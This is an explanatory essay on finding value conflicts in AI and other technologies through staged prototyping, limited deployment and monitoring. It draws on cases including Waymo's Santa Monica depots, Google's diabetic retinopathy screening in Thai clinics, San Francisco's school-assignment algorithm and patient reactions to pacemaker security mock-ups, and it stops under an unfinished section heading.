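# Staged prototyping and limited deployment for discovering value conflicts in AI systems

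## Value conflicts and the stages of testing an AI system

Staged testing of an AI system means trying it with a few people before releasing it to many, and using the results to decide whether to continue. Developers show mock-ups to the people concerned, run the system on real cases without acting on its output, release it to a limited group, monitor its use, and change or withdraw it when something goes wrong. These steps reveal value conflicts as well as technical faults. Value conflicts can arise even when a system meets every requirement its developers set, because it may give people more of one thing they care about and less of another.

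Santa Monica, California, has had such a conflict since November 2024, when Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began charging its cars in two lots next to people's homes. Palisades News reported in *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints* that federal and state rules require electric cars to beep as they reverse, so that pedestrians and cyclists notice them. The cars beeped at all hours and neighbours lost sleep. In a statement carried by KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, Waymo said city staff had found no breach of the noise standards. Some residents still blocked the entrances with cones, cars and their own bodies, even though the cars followed the safety rule and, by the company's account, the noise standards.

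After months of complaints, Waymo turned down the beeps inside its depots in consultation with federal regulators, as the Santa Monica Daily Press reported in *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots*. The dispute continued, and *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) lists other grievances: humming, flashing lights, staff working late and traffic in the alley. In July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the judge reasoned that overnight operations harmed residents more than a ban would harm Waymo, which could charge its cars by day. In September an appeal court suspended the order pending the appeal, and the trial has yet to take place.

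A value conflict occurs when a system cannot fully serve two values at once, or when the people affected by it disagree about which values matter, how much they matter, or what they require. "Value" here means roughly what people hold important in life, above all in ethical matters. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) points out in *Design for values* that discrimination is not valuable just because some people find it important to treat those of another race differently. Designers who collect people's wishes still have to ask which ones there is good reason to honour.

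Direct stakeholders, such as Waymo's passengers, use the system. Indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. They include the neighbours on Broadway and the pedestrians the beeping is meant to protect.

### Conflicts between values and conflicts between people

Even a designer working alone can face a conflict between two values, because such a conflict doesn't require people to disagree. Van de Poel's example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but a low weight makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes.

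Stakeholders can also disagree with one another about four things that van de Poel distinguishes: whether a value is relevant, how much weight it should have, how to conceive of it, and how to specify it for the system at hand. The distinction is useful in practice because a remedy for one kind of disagreement may not help with another.

Relevance is in dispute when one party thinks a value has no bearing on the system. For example, a navigation app might send drivers down a residential street to save them four minutes. Its makers set out to shorten journeys, and the app does that well. Residents think that quiet and their children's safety should count too. The two sides can't discuss a trade-off until the makers accept that these values are relevant.

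In a dispute about relative weight, people accept the same values but rank them differently. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI, the company he heads, puts safety before privacy and freedom for teenagers who use its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company would estimate each user's age from how they use the chatbot, treat doubtful cases as under 18, and might ask for identity documents in some countries. He called asking for documents a privacy compromise for adults. He expected some people to disagree, and an adult who cares about all three values could well do so.

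OpenAI launched the resulting product in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*. By October, testers at Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's media use, had found that it did not reliably deliver the value OpenAI had put first. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers who posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, without setting off a parental alert. These examples do not establish a failure rate, and other guardrails worked. But they do show a technical fault and a value conflict occurring together, because adults lose some privacy for a protection that teenagers do not always get.

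People who agree on how much a value matters may still hold different conceptions of it. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app, and an AI symptom checker would raise the same problem. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs screens where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. On a third conception, called contextual integrity, information should flow only where the norms of the setting allow, such as to one's doctor but not to one's employer, and the designers have to build those norms in beforehand. An app that provides secrecy can easily disappoint someone who wants control.

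Specification is the most technical of the four. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that builds a system to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. Everyone involved wants it to be free from bias. One official may take this to mean leaving ethnicity out of the data. Another may want postal codes left out as well, because they can stand in for ethnicity. Someone else may require that the selection itself be even-handed, whatever the inputs. A system can leave out ethnicity and still select people unevenly, so the officials may discover that they disagree only when they see the list of selected people.

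### Value sensitive design and the values hierarchy

Value sensitive design is a method for considering human values throughout the making of a technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began it in human-computer interaction, and van de Poel dates its development from the 1980s. It combines three kinds of inquiry, which a team may run in any order and repeat. Conceptual inquiry clarifies what the values mean and where they might conflict. Empirical inquiry identifies the stakeholders and what they care about. Technical inquiry examines how existing technology affects those values and how a new design could affect them.

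Researchers have long disagreed about where the values should come from. Friedman and colleagues offered a list of thirteen, including privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness, while critics prefer to ask the stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel think either approach can miss something. A list may omit values that matter in a particular place. Stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, or the team may not think to invite them, which is a real risk with people who live next to a system but never use it.

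Values are too abstract to build from directly. Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a tool for translating them into norms, which spell out what respecting or pursuing a value means in a given setting, and then into design requirements, which an engineer can build and check. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, uses autonomy as its example. One norm under autonomy is not to steer users' decisions. The requirements under that norm are to show users all the options open to them, inform them about the rival options, and set out the pros and cons.

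Each step from one level to the next is a judgement rather than a deduction. Autonomy doesn't entail a screen of pros and cons, for example. Someone judged that such a screen would serve autonomy, and that judgement may be wrong, or right in one place and wrong in another. A system can therefore meet every requirement and still fail to serve the value behind them.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. The reversing beep is there to keep people on foot safe by warning them. In a closed lot at three in the morning, there are few people to warn apart from the staff, so the beep does little for safety but disturbs the neighbours a good deal. That is presumably why there was room to lower the volume. A post from the Delft Design for Values Institute, *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do*, makes the general point in its title. Safety and sleep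 are compatible in the abstract, but they conflicted in Santa Monica because of a particular beeper, the charging schedule and the location of the lots beside people's homes.

Critics of value sensitive design argue that a technology's use, not its design, determines which values it serves. Van de Poel grants that this is partly true. Design determines what users can do with a system but not what they will do, so a team has to let people try some version of it to find out.

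### Four phases, and why the last one does not end

Umbrello and van de Poel adapt the method to AI in four phases, which a team goes through repeatedly.

1. Context analysis. The team studies the setting in which people will use the system, including social norms that affect how they understand a value such as fairness.
2. Value identification. Values come from three sources. Some are goods the system should promote, for which the authors turn to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Others are values it must respect, and here they borrow from a European Union expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how the system works and that someone answers for it. The rest come from the setting and its stakeholders.
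3. Design requirements. The team translates the values, with the hierarchy or some similar tool. Values to promote usually become goals to meet as far as possible. Values to respect become limits that no acceptable design may cross.
4. Prototyping. The team builds versions that meet the requirements and tests them, first in controlled conditions and then in the real setting.

In ordinary engineering, the fourth phase ends when the product ships. Umbrello and van de Poel extend it over the system's whole life because of machine learning. Even if the tax office's engineers remove ethnicity, then postal codes, and then correct training data that represented some groups badly, the system may still learn to be biased. If it learns by imitating experienced officials, it may pick up their prejudices. If it learns from which past investigations uncovered fraud, it may act as if it followed a biased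 rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it arises from the learning, and opaque, because people cannot readily see it. They say a learning system can "disembody" the values its designers put in.

The argument is strongest for systems that go on learning after release. A model whose internal settings stay fixed does not drift by itself, but an early check can still go out of date because its makers replace it with new versions and people find new uses for it. Values also shift. Van de Poel mentions that people near someone wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, found it intrusive even when it was not recording, which made privacy a matter of shared space as well as data. Analysis beforehand tends to miss such effects.

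### The Corona Datenspende app

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the four phases by applying them to an existing app. On 7 April 2020 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal agency for disease control, released Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation"). Owners of smartwatches and fitness trackers could use it to send the institute their heart rate, sleep and activity data, together with their age, height, weight, gender and postal code. The institute wanted to estimate where and how fast the coronavirus was spreading. Its launch statement, *Mit Daten von Fitnessarmbändern und Smartwatches mehr über die Verbreitung des Coronavirus*, said that use was voluntary and pseudonymous and that the institute would never know a user's name or address.

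The Corona-Datenspende-App was not a contact-tracing app, although Umbrello and van de Poel call it one. An article on PTA in Love, a German site for pharmacy assistants, made this clear at the time (*Corona-Datenspende-App*). Much of what Umbrello and van de Poel write about behaviour therefore applies better to tracing apps in general than to this app.

Their analysis separates what designers can settle on their own from what depends on users. Privacy is their main example of a value that technical choices can address, through pseudonyms in place of names, storage on the phone and automatic deletion after a set period. Experience with the app suggests that even these choices need outside testing. Twelve days after the launch, Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch (2020) published *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI*, a security analysis for the hackers' association Chaos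 Computer Club. They reported that stored login credentials gave access to donors' names, which undercut the pseudonyms, and warned that someone could feed in false data to steer public health measures.

Other effects depend on what people do once an app exists. Employers might insist on it, or transport companies might make it a condition of travel, and people would then have little choice about using a supposedly voluntary app. People under that pressure might switch off their phones to hide their contacts. Users who felt protected might keep less distance from others, so that the app would contribute to the spread of disease. Umbrello and van de Poel hold that no one can reliably predict such behaviour without at least a small test in the real setting.

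However, Umbrello and van de Poel cite an open letter in which sixty scientists and experts in the Netherlands named several of these dangers of tracing apps in advance. A letter cannot establish the size of an effect, such as whether one user in a hundred grows careless or one in three, and the case for or against an app may depend on that.

They therefore advise running a series of trials, beginning with mock-ups and a very small group and moving to larger and larger settings, much as researchers do with new drugs. This way, the fewest people face the system while its makers know least about it. If a trial brings up a value that nobody had considered, the team goes back through the phases. The comparison with drug trials is limited, though, because some conflicts arise only at scale. A small trial can show whether users grow careless, but it can't show whether employers will demand that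 people use an app, because no employer will demand one that only two hundred people have.

The Robert Koch Institute released its Corona-Datenspende app to the public without small trials first. More than 300,000 people joined in the first week, according to PTA in Love. The Bundesregierung's *Nutzen der Corona-Datenspende-App zur Bekämpfung von Corona*, a government reply to questions in the German parliament, gives the institute's later figures of over 500,000 downloads and 70 million donated data sets. Umbrello and van de Poel attribute the direct release to the urgency of the epidemic and suspect that it was unwise, but they don't estimate the harm a delay would have caused. Corona-Datenspende's *Changes in vital data after a COVID-19 infection* describes a later, second version of the app, which included short questionnaires to help researchers interpret the heart-rate and sleep data.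 One asked for the date and result of a donor's first PCR test.

The app illustrates the four proposed phases but does not test them, since the authors acknowledge that they applied the phases only after the fact. Three years later, van de Poel wrote that there seemed to be few good examples of such methods being applied in practice from start to finish, to several values, and then systematically evaluated. He also wrote that there was not yet a good way to check whether a design embodies the values its makers intended.

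### The sequence of stages

Umbrello and van de Poel use "prototyping" to cover everything from a paper mock-up to a system that millions of people use daily. Dividing it into stages makes it easier to see who bears the risk at each stage and what a developer might learn.

| Stage | What happens | Who is exposed | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-stage analysis | Impact assessment, expert review, consultation on paper, tests on stored data | Nobody yet | Errors on past cases; conflicts that people can foresee |
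| Prototype | People react to a mock-up or an early working version | The participants | What they want or object to once they have something concrete in front of them |
| Silent trial | The system runs on real cases while the operator keeps its output from affecting the people concerned | Nobody through a decision, though the system processes real people's data | Accuracy on current cases, and differences between groups |
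| Replay test | A new model answers the openings of past real conversations | Nobody receives the answers; the old conversations are the material | How the new model would have responded to realistic requests |
| Limited deployment, or pilot | Live use with real consequences, within limits on users, place, time or function | The chosen users and the indirect stakeholders around them | How people behave: reliance, workarounds, refusals, complaints |
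| Monitoring | The operator collects and reads signals about the system in use, from automatic measurements to complaints | Everyone the system reaches | Rare or slow effects, and conflicts that need scale |
| Rollback or recall | The operator returns users to an earlier version, or takes the system out of use or corrects it in place | Everyone who had come to rely on it | Whether withdrawal works, and whom it hurts |
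| Revision | The team changes the system and sends it back to an earlier stage | Whoever that stage exposes | Whether the change removed the conflict or moved it elsewhere |

An A/B test compares two versions of a system by giving the new one to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. A/B tests usually take place during limited deployment, but companies with many users also run them long after release. Monitoring starts with the first live users and continues for as long as the system runs.

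Between stages, a developer can set a gate, which is a condition fixed in advance that the system must meet before it moves to a larger stage. Separate conditions determine whether it is acceptable to expose the public at all. For the Datenspende app, one gate might have been that outside security testers could not obtain a donor's name. The Chaos Computer Club would then have analyzed the app before the first 300,000 people joined, rather than after.

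## Why analysis before use misses value conflicts

Outside testers could have found the Datenspende app's exposed credentials before the launch, because the fault was in the app itself. Many value conflicts are harder to find this way because they arise from how a system interacts with a particular place and the habits of the people there. A developer who has only the system, its requirements and some stored data lacks information about that place and those habits.

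David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Software is somewhat easier to change than a motorway, since an engineer can alter a threshold in an afternoon, but contracts, staff training and official approvals soon make a program harder to change.

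Analysis before use can miss value conflicts for at least four reasons. Real inputs differ from test data. Requirements that are compatible on paper compete for the same time or money in practice. People adapt to the system. And a value may take on its meaning, or become relevant, only once people use the system.

### Real inputs differ from test data

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early detection prevents the worst outcomes. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry wanted to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region but was reaching fewer than half. Google had a model that analyzes photographs of the retina, which looked like an obvious way to help.

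Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested Google's model on about 25,000 stored photographs from the Thai screening programme. The model caught 97% of the images with disease serious enough to refer (its sensitivity), while the programme's human graders caught 74%. The model correctly cleared 96% of healthy images (its specificity), and the graders cleared 98%. Specialists had re-examined mainly the images on which model and grader disagreed. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated that a full re-examination would have lowered sensitivity to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders.

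Before calculating these results, the researchers excluded 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the human grader, the model or both had found them too poor to grade. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a model reads pictures, though the researchers warned that it may have inflated the result. It also removed the kind of image that would cause trouble later in a clinic, where someone has to decide what happens to a patient whose photograph can't be graded and who is waiting for an answer.

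Medical models often perform worse at sites other than those that supplied their data. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a comparison of seven eye-screening algorithms already in clinical use, whose sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%. Users also introduce unfamiliar inputs. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab did worse than a Google search when volunteers used them, because of how the volunteers asked their questions.

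A technical fault can affect a value that nobody had connected with it. *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives*, a study of a World Health Organization app for skin diseases in Kenya, reports that the app repeatedly showed the error message "not human skin" when health workers photographed patients during consultations. An engineer who saw this message in a laboratory would just try again, but it is insulting when it appears in front of a patient.

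### A quality rule in eleven Thai clinics

Google tried its eye-screening model in eleven clinics in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how the nurses worked with it. Over eight months, the researchers visited regularly, watched eye screenings, and asked nurses what they expected of the system and later what they thought of it. A separate study measured the model's accuracy in the same period, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

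Until then, nurses had photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches that covered several weeks. Answers typically took another week or two, and the whole wait could reach ten weeks, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede and colleagues found that nurses also wanted to learn from the model's readings and to use them as proof when doctors dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

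The system did not grade photographs that fell below a set standard of image quality, because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear can lose their sight. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinic then had to tell those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't get time off work.

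When the system rejected photographs, the nurses retook them or tried to edit them. They were frustrated at having to refer patients even when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared the time, money and travel an on-the-spot referral would require of patients.

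Slow internet made the queue longer. The system processed images on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. With one photograph per eye and one upload at a time, a clinic could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour, even without retakes. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

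The requirements behind this were all reasonable: grade only clear images, give patients a quick answer, and spare them needless journeys. A design team could write them down without noticing a contradiction, and in a bright room with a fast connection they would hardly conflict. In these clinics, however, every rejected image took up either minutes of a nurse's time or a day of a patient's, so diagnostic safety and access to care competed for the same limited time.

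The rule had some support from specialists. In the earlier test on stored images, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked specialists to settle a sample of cases in which the model and the human grader disagreed about whether an image was good enough. The specialists agreed with the model 71% of the time. Simply loosening the standard would therefore have improved access at some risk of missed disease, so this is a value conflict as well as a technical problem.

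The researchers responded by changing the study's protocol. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records to decide whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients the trip but took more of the specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand. The team later held workshops where nurses, camera operators and specialists designed new ways of working for future sites.

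The field study also found benefits, which critics tend to leave out. A nurse could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared less about whether a machine or a person read their images than about what the visit would be like.

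### Screening in Thailand and India since then

The model's accuracy held up in live use. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its recommendation on the spot, and retina specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the model's sensitivity was 91% and the specialists' was 85%, with about equal specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many patients traveled because of an ungradable image.

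India has the longer record. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the model after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They drew 4,537 images at random from 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists grade them. Among gradable images, sensitivity for the severe stages of the disease was 97%. The model graded the remaining severe cases as milder, but still serious enough for referral, so it missed no severe case in the sample that needed one. The sample had only 146 severe cases, however, so this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Brant, Singh and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019.

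Image quality was still a problem, with the model rating 20.9% of the Indian photographs ungradable and the ophthalmologists 13.1%. For patients over 60 the model's figure was 32.5%, more than double that for younger people, possibly because older eyes are more often cloudy and their pupils open less fully. Clinics tried up to three photographs per eye and then dilated the pupils. Any patient who still had an ungradable eye was then referred. Brant and colleagues acknowledge the burden on patients and the health system, but say they set the threshold to favour diagnostic accuracy and that each institution could in principle set its own.

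The Thai study let hospitals see that a setting engineers might have regarded as technical is a choice, though the conflict remains. The Indian data also show that older patients bear more of the burden.

Google has licensed the model to partners in both countries. *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reports that the partners aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, and that Google expects about one million of these to be in Thailand. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the model had provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. But a count of screenings doesn't show how many referred patients got to a specialist, which for them is the point of being screened.

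### People adapt to the system

Designers have to make assumptions about how people will behave, but the design itself can change that behavior. Van de Poel gives the example of the rebound effect, in which a product that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people run it more, and the saving may vanish. The nurses who steered patients away from the Thai study were adapting too. An accuracy test on stored photographs can't detect this kind of response because it doesn't involve nurses.

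San Francisco's school district discovered how far adaptation can go with an algorithm that used no machine learning and had a mathematical proof behind it. The district adopted the algorithm in 2011 to reverse racial isolation in its schools, give children equal access to good ones, and make the assignment process transparent. Families could rank as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city. Siblings of current pupils had first priority at an elementary school, followed by children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores.

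The district used a variant of a procedure called top trading cycles. In its basic form, each child points to the highest school on the family's list that still has room, and each school points to the remaining child with the highest priority there. These pointers always form at least one loop of children and schools. Every child in a loop gets the school they are pointing to, and the procedure repeats with the remaining children and places. By the time a child gets a place, any school the family ranked higher is already full, and a false ranking could not have kept a seat open there. Economists call such a procedure strategy-proof because families gain nothing by misstating what they want.

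Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, investigated why the system disappointed the district. They compared the policy documents with interviews of 13 parents, 128 online posts by parents, and the 2017 applications of 4,594 future kindergartners. The proof was sound, but it depended on families knowing what they wanted, trusting the procedure and reporting their wishes truthfully. None of the interviewed parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", although chance only broke ties. They swapped contradictory tips, such as listing as many schools as possible or listing only two. Some advised visiting the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year, both of which are easier for a parent with time to spare.

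The application data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Families with the neighbourhood priority listed 5.5 schools on average, while other families listed 11.6. The authors suspect that better-off families were applying more strategically, but they concede that families with priority may have listed fewer schools because they were confident of getting in, since 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of the rest.

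By the measure the algorithm was designed to optimise, 96% is an excellent result. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where on average 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% for other children. The priority did help, because the figure for their neighbourhood schools was 32%, but it couldn't help a family reach a school across town. One mother, whose household had no car, said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for her kindergartner with special needs. The district wanted both family choice and integration, and its algorithm optimised for choice. Because families' wishes also differed by race and income, an algorithm that satisfies them efficiently will reproduce that pattern in the classrooms.

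In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased since the algorithm's introduction and voted to replace it. This doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the increase, since a city and its families change in seven years. Most of the parents interviewed were well educated, only one reported a low income and none identified as Black, so the interviews provide little evidence about the families the priority was meant for. The obvious remedy, a return to neighbourhood assignment, would create another conflict. Parents near popular schools were pushing for it, but in one year 54% of applicants had not listed their local school.

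### Values change as people use a technology

The unexpected conflicts described so far involve fixed values, but values can also change. Van de Poel distinguishes five ways this can happen. A new value may gain prominence in society, as sustainability did in the later twentieth century. A value that seemed irrelevant to a technology may become relevant, often because of an unexpected effect. The weight of a value may also change, as may the best conception of it or the way designers should specify it. Stakeholders can also disagree about the last four, and a team that settles those questions in a workshop may have to reconsider them a year after release.

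Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argued in *Ethics from Within* (2019) that this makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Collingridge's problem was that nobody knows early on what a technology will do to society. Kudina and Verbeek add that nobody knows what it will do to the values people will use to judge it, either. They consider scenarios about future morality too speculative to rely on, but a team that waits for long experience with the technology may find it too entrenched to change.

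They propose studying a technology when it is introduced, as people first encounter it and try to put into words what bothers or attracts them. They examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people argued about privacy and what they took the word to mean. Van de Poel's remark about people minding the camera even when it was idle comes from their work. A designer who thinks of privacy as control over data would add a recording light and restrict video storage, but neither does much for someone who objects to being in front of the camera at all.

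The method is inexpensive, can be used early, and catches indirect stakeholders, whom user testing tends to miss. But commenters are self-selected, and some may never have met anyone wearing the device. Their reactions are evidence of which meanings of privacy people have in mind, but only weak evidence of how common each one is or whether it will last. People got used to cameras in phones, for example. A first reaction may be an early sign of a lasting conflict or just shock at something new, and only further observation can show which.

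### Were these conflicts foreseeable?

One objection is that somebody usually did foresee the problem, or would have if asked. Okolo (2020) makes this argument about the Thai clinics in *AI in the "Real World"*. Nurses and patients knew how screening worked there, and in her view their contributions would have prevented the oversights if Google had used its human-centred methods before deployment. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*, which proposes checks before medical AI is launched, judges the Thai deployment more harshly, as a "No-Go" case that reduced the quality of care.

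Much of this is right, since anyone who had stood in the clinics could have noticed the dim light and the slow connection. Fifteen percent of the stored images were already ungradable. In April 2019, four months after the live trial began, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a paper calling for research on how camera operators would react to immediate feedback about image quality.

But Okolo notes that the researchers did fieldwork before the deployment as well as after it. Her argument is stronger if it concerns an earlier point, before Google had trained the model and fixed its standard for images. The "No-Go" verdict also does not account for the kind of deployment this was. Patients consented to a supervised study, the researchers changed the protocol when they saw the harm, and the model turned out to catch more sight-threatening disease than the specialists did. Refusing to start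 would have prevented the wasted journeys, but also the earlier diagnoses.

The San Francisco school district had less excuse for not foreseeing its problems. It had used some form of school choice for almost forty years and presumably had records of which schools families chose. Running the new algorithm on those old preference lists would have given a fair idea of how segregated the results would be, and the district could have done this at the design stage, without a live trial. Robertson and colleagues also think that early talks with parents might have revealed how much their acceptance depended on trust in the district. But the old lists could not have shown how families would change their choices once the rules changed.

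It is hard to find a value conflict whose general kind nobody could have foreseen. The best candidates are particular responses, such as nurses quietly talking patients out of a study meant to help them, or people being bothered by a camera that is switched off. Someone might have imagined either response, among a hundred others, but would have had little reason to single it out. Critics look more accurate in hindsight than they were, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. A developer with a list of forty plausible dangers still has to find out which are real and how large they are.

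In other cases, people in a position to know warn the developer about a specific conflict, and the developer goes ahead anyway. An advisory council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to a screening model before the city tried it, and some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update to its GPT-4o model before the company released it. Calling such conflicts "unforeseen" understates the developer's responsibility, because the mistake was the decision to proceed, and more foresight would not have prevented it.

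A trial can still be useful after someone has warned of a problem. It can replace "some images will be too poor" with "more than a fifth", which is harder for a project manager to dismiss. It can show who is harmed, and it lets a team try a remedy and see whether that works, as the revised referral protocol did. It may also prove the critics wrong. But it can't make anyone act on the result, and a developer who doesn't want to listen can use a trial to put off the argument.

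A trial also burdens its participants. Where the evidence for a warning is already good, the developer should fix the problem first and save the trial for what remains uncertain. For example, a developer could have found out that a clinic's internet was slow without a trial involving patients who queued from six in the morning.

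## Prototypes tried out with the people affected

A prototype session lets a team hear objections before anyone depends on the system. If the idea is bad, the participants lose an hour or two, and the team has built so little that it can still drop the idea.

### How a session finds a conflict

The clearest example of the procedure does not involve AI. Newer pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate by radio, so a doctor can adjust them from a few metres away. In 2008 researchers showed that a stranger with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator or make it deliver a large shock. A password would stop the stranger, but it might also stop an emergency team at another hospital from switching the device off before surgery. Engineers had several ideas for balancing security against safety, and in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*,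 Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) presented eight of them to patients.

The first step is to choose whom to ask. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, advise designers to look for direct and indirect stakeholders, and to give reasons for including or leaving out a group. Denning and colleagues recruited patients at a Boston heart clinic and reported on 13 of them. Doctors would also have to work with any such system, and Denning, Friedman and colleagues (2014) consulted medical staff in a follow-up study, *Beyond Usability*.

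Researchers often invite people who can speak for a group instead of the group itself. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in city government, counted municipal staff as direct stakeholders. It counted ombudsmen and civil-society organisations as indirect stakeholders because they understood the effects on citizens. Such people are easier to find and need less explained to them, but an ombudsman presumably knows most about the citizens who complain.

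Next, the team needs something for people to react to. The pacemaker researchers used physical objects, such as a bracelet with a password on the back and a sticker that stood in for a tattoo. They kept the objects rough to suggest that the designs could still change. The objects helped patients remember eight systems, but some patients judged the look of the object rather than the idea. The researchers had tried to reduce this problem by showing two versions of the wristband.

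Friedman and colleagues suggest asking participants whether it is all right for a technology to do something, and why. An interviewer can also describe two people with opposing views and ask which one the participant agrees with more. The "why" matters most, because people can reject the same feature for unrelated reasons. A Jewish patient said she associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps, while another patient associated tattoos with drunks. One patient said the bracelet would make her feel like an invalid. Some disliked an implant that would open itself to any doctor's equipment in an emergency, because it would do so without telling them.

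Security specialists at conferences had repeatedly suggested the tattoo to the researchers. The researchers expected patients to dislike it and included it partly to check. Eleven patients gave ratings clear enough to count:

| Mock-up | Liked it | Disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracelet with a password | 0 | 3 |
| Visible tattoo of a password | 1 | 6 |
| Tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
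| Wristband that blocks strangers while worn | 0 | 4 |
| The same wristband, with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency calls | 5 | 3 |
| The same wristband, with an extra function the patient chooses | 0 | 4 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 |

### Value dams and value flows

A team can turn such reactions into decisions by sorting the options into value dams and value flows. A dam is an option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team removes it. Flows are the remaining options that many people want, and the team builds the design around them. Friedman and colleagues mention a working threshold of about 7 to 10% for a dam, but call the right figure an open research question.

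The case for treating dislikes and likes differently is that strong objections from a few people may point to a serious harm that an average would hide. Even if most people don't mind the tattoo, it is still unacceptable to the woman who thinks of the camps. But a low threshold lets a small group block something that others badly need, and the count depends on who happened to take part. With eleven people, a single objector is 9%, so the usual threshold comes close to giving everyone a veto.

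Applying the rule strictly to the pacemaker ratings would have left only the handheld device, which three of the eleven patients liked. Denning and colleagues instead looked for a set of systems in which every patient would have at least one they did not dislike, and as many as possible would have one they liked. The handheld device was enough to meet the first condition. Adding the wristband with the alarm raised the number of patients with a system they liked from three to seven. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised it to nine, because the two people who liked the tattoo liked neither of the others. The remaining two patients liked none of the systems offered.

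Offering patients a choice of systems eases the conflict between security and self-image but worsens the original conflict between security and emergency access. Medical staff find it harder to use several systems quickly than one, and slower access in an emergency makes patients less safe.

The patients were also giving opinions about objects they handled during an interview. A wristband protects its owner only if the owner keeps it charged and wears it for years. Ten of twelve patients said they were not worried that someone would tamper with their implant, although seven of nine thought that future devices should have protection. A person with both opinions might approve of the wristband and then not wear it. An interview session can reveal a reason for refusing a device more reliably than it can predict whether someone will use it.

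### From an unfinished story to a working model

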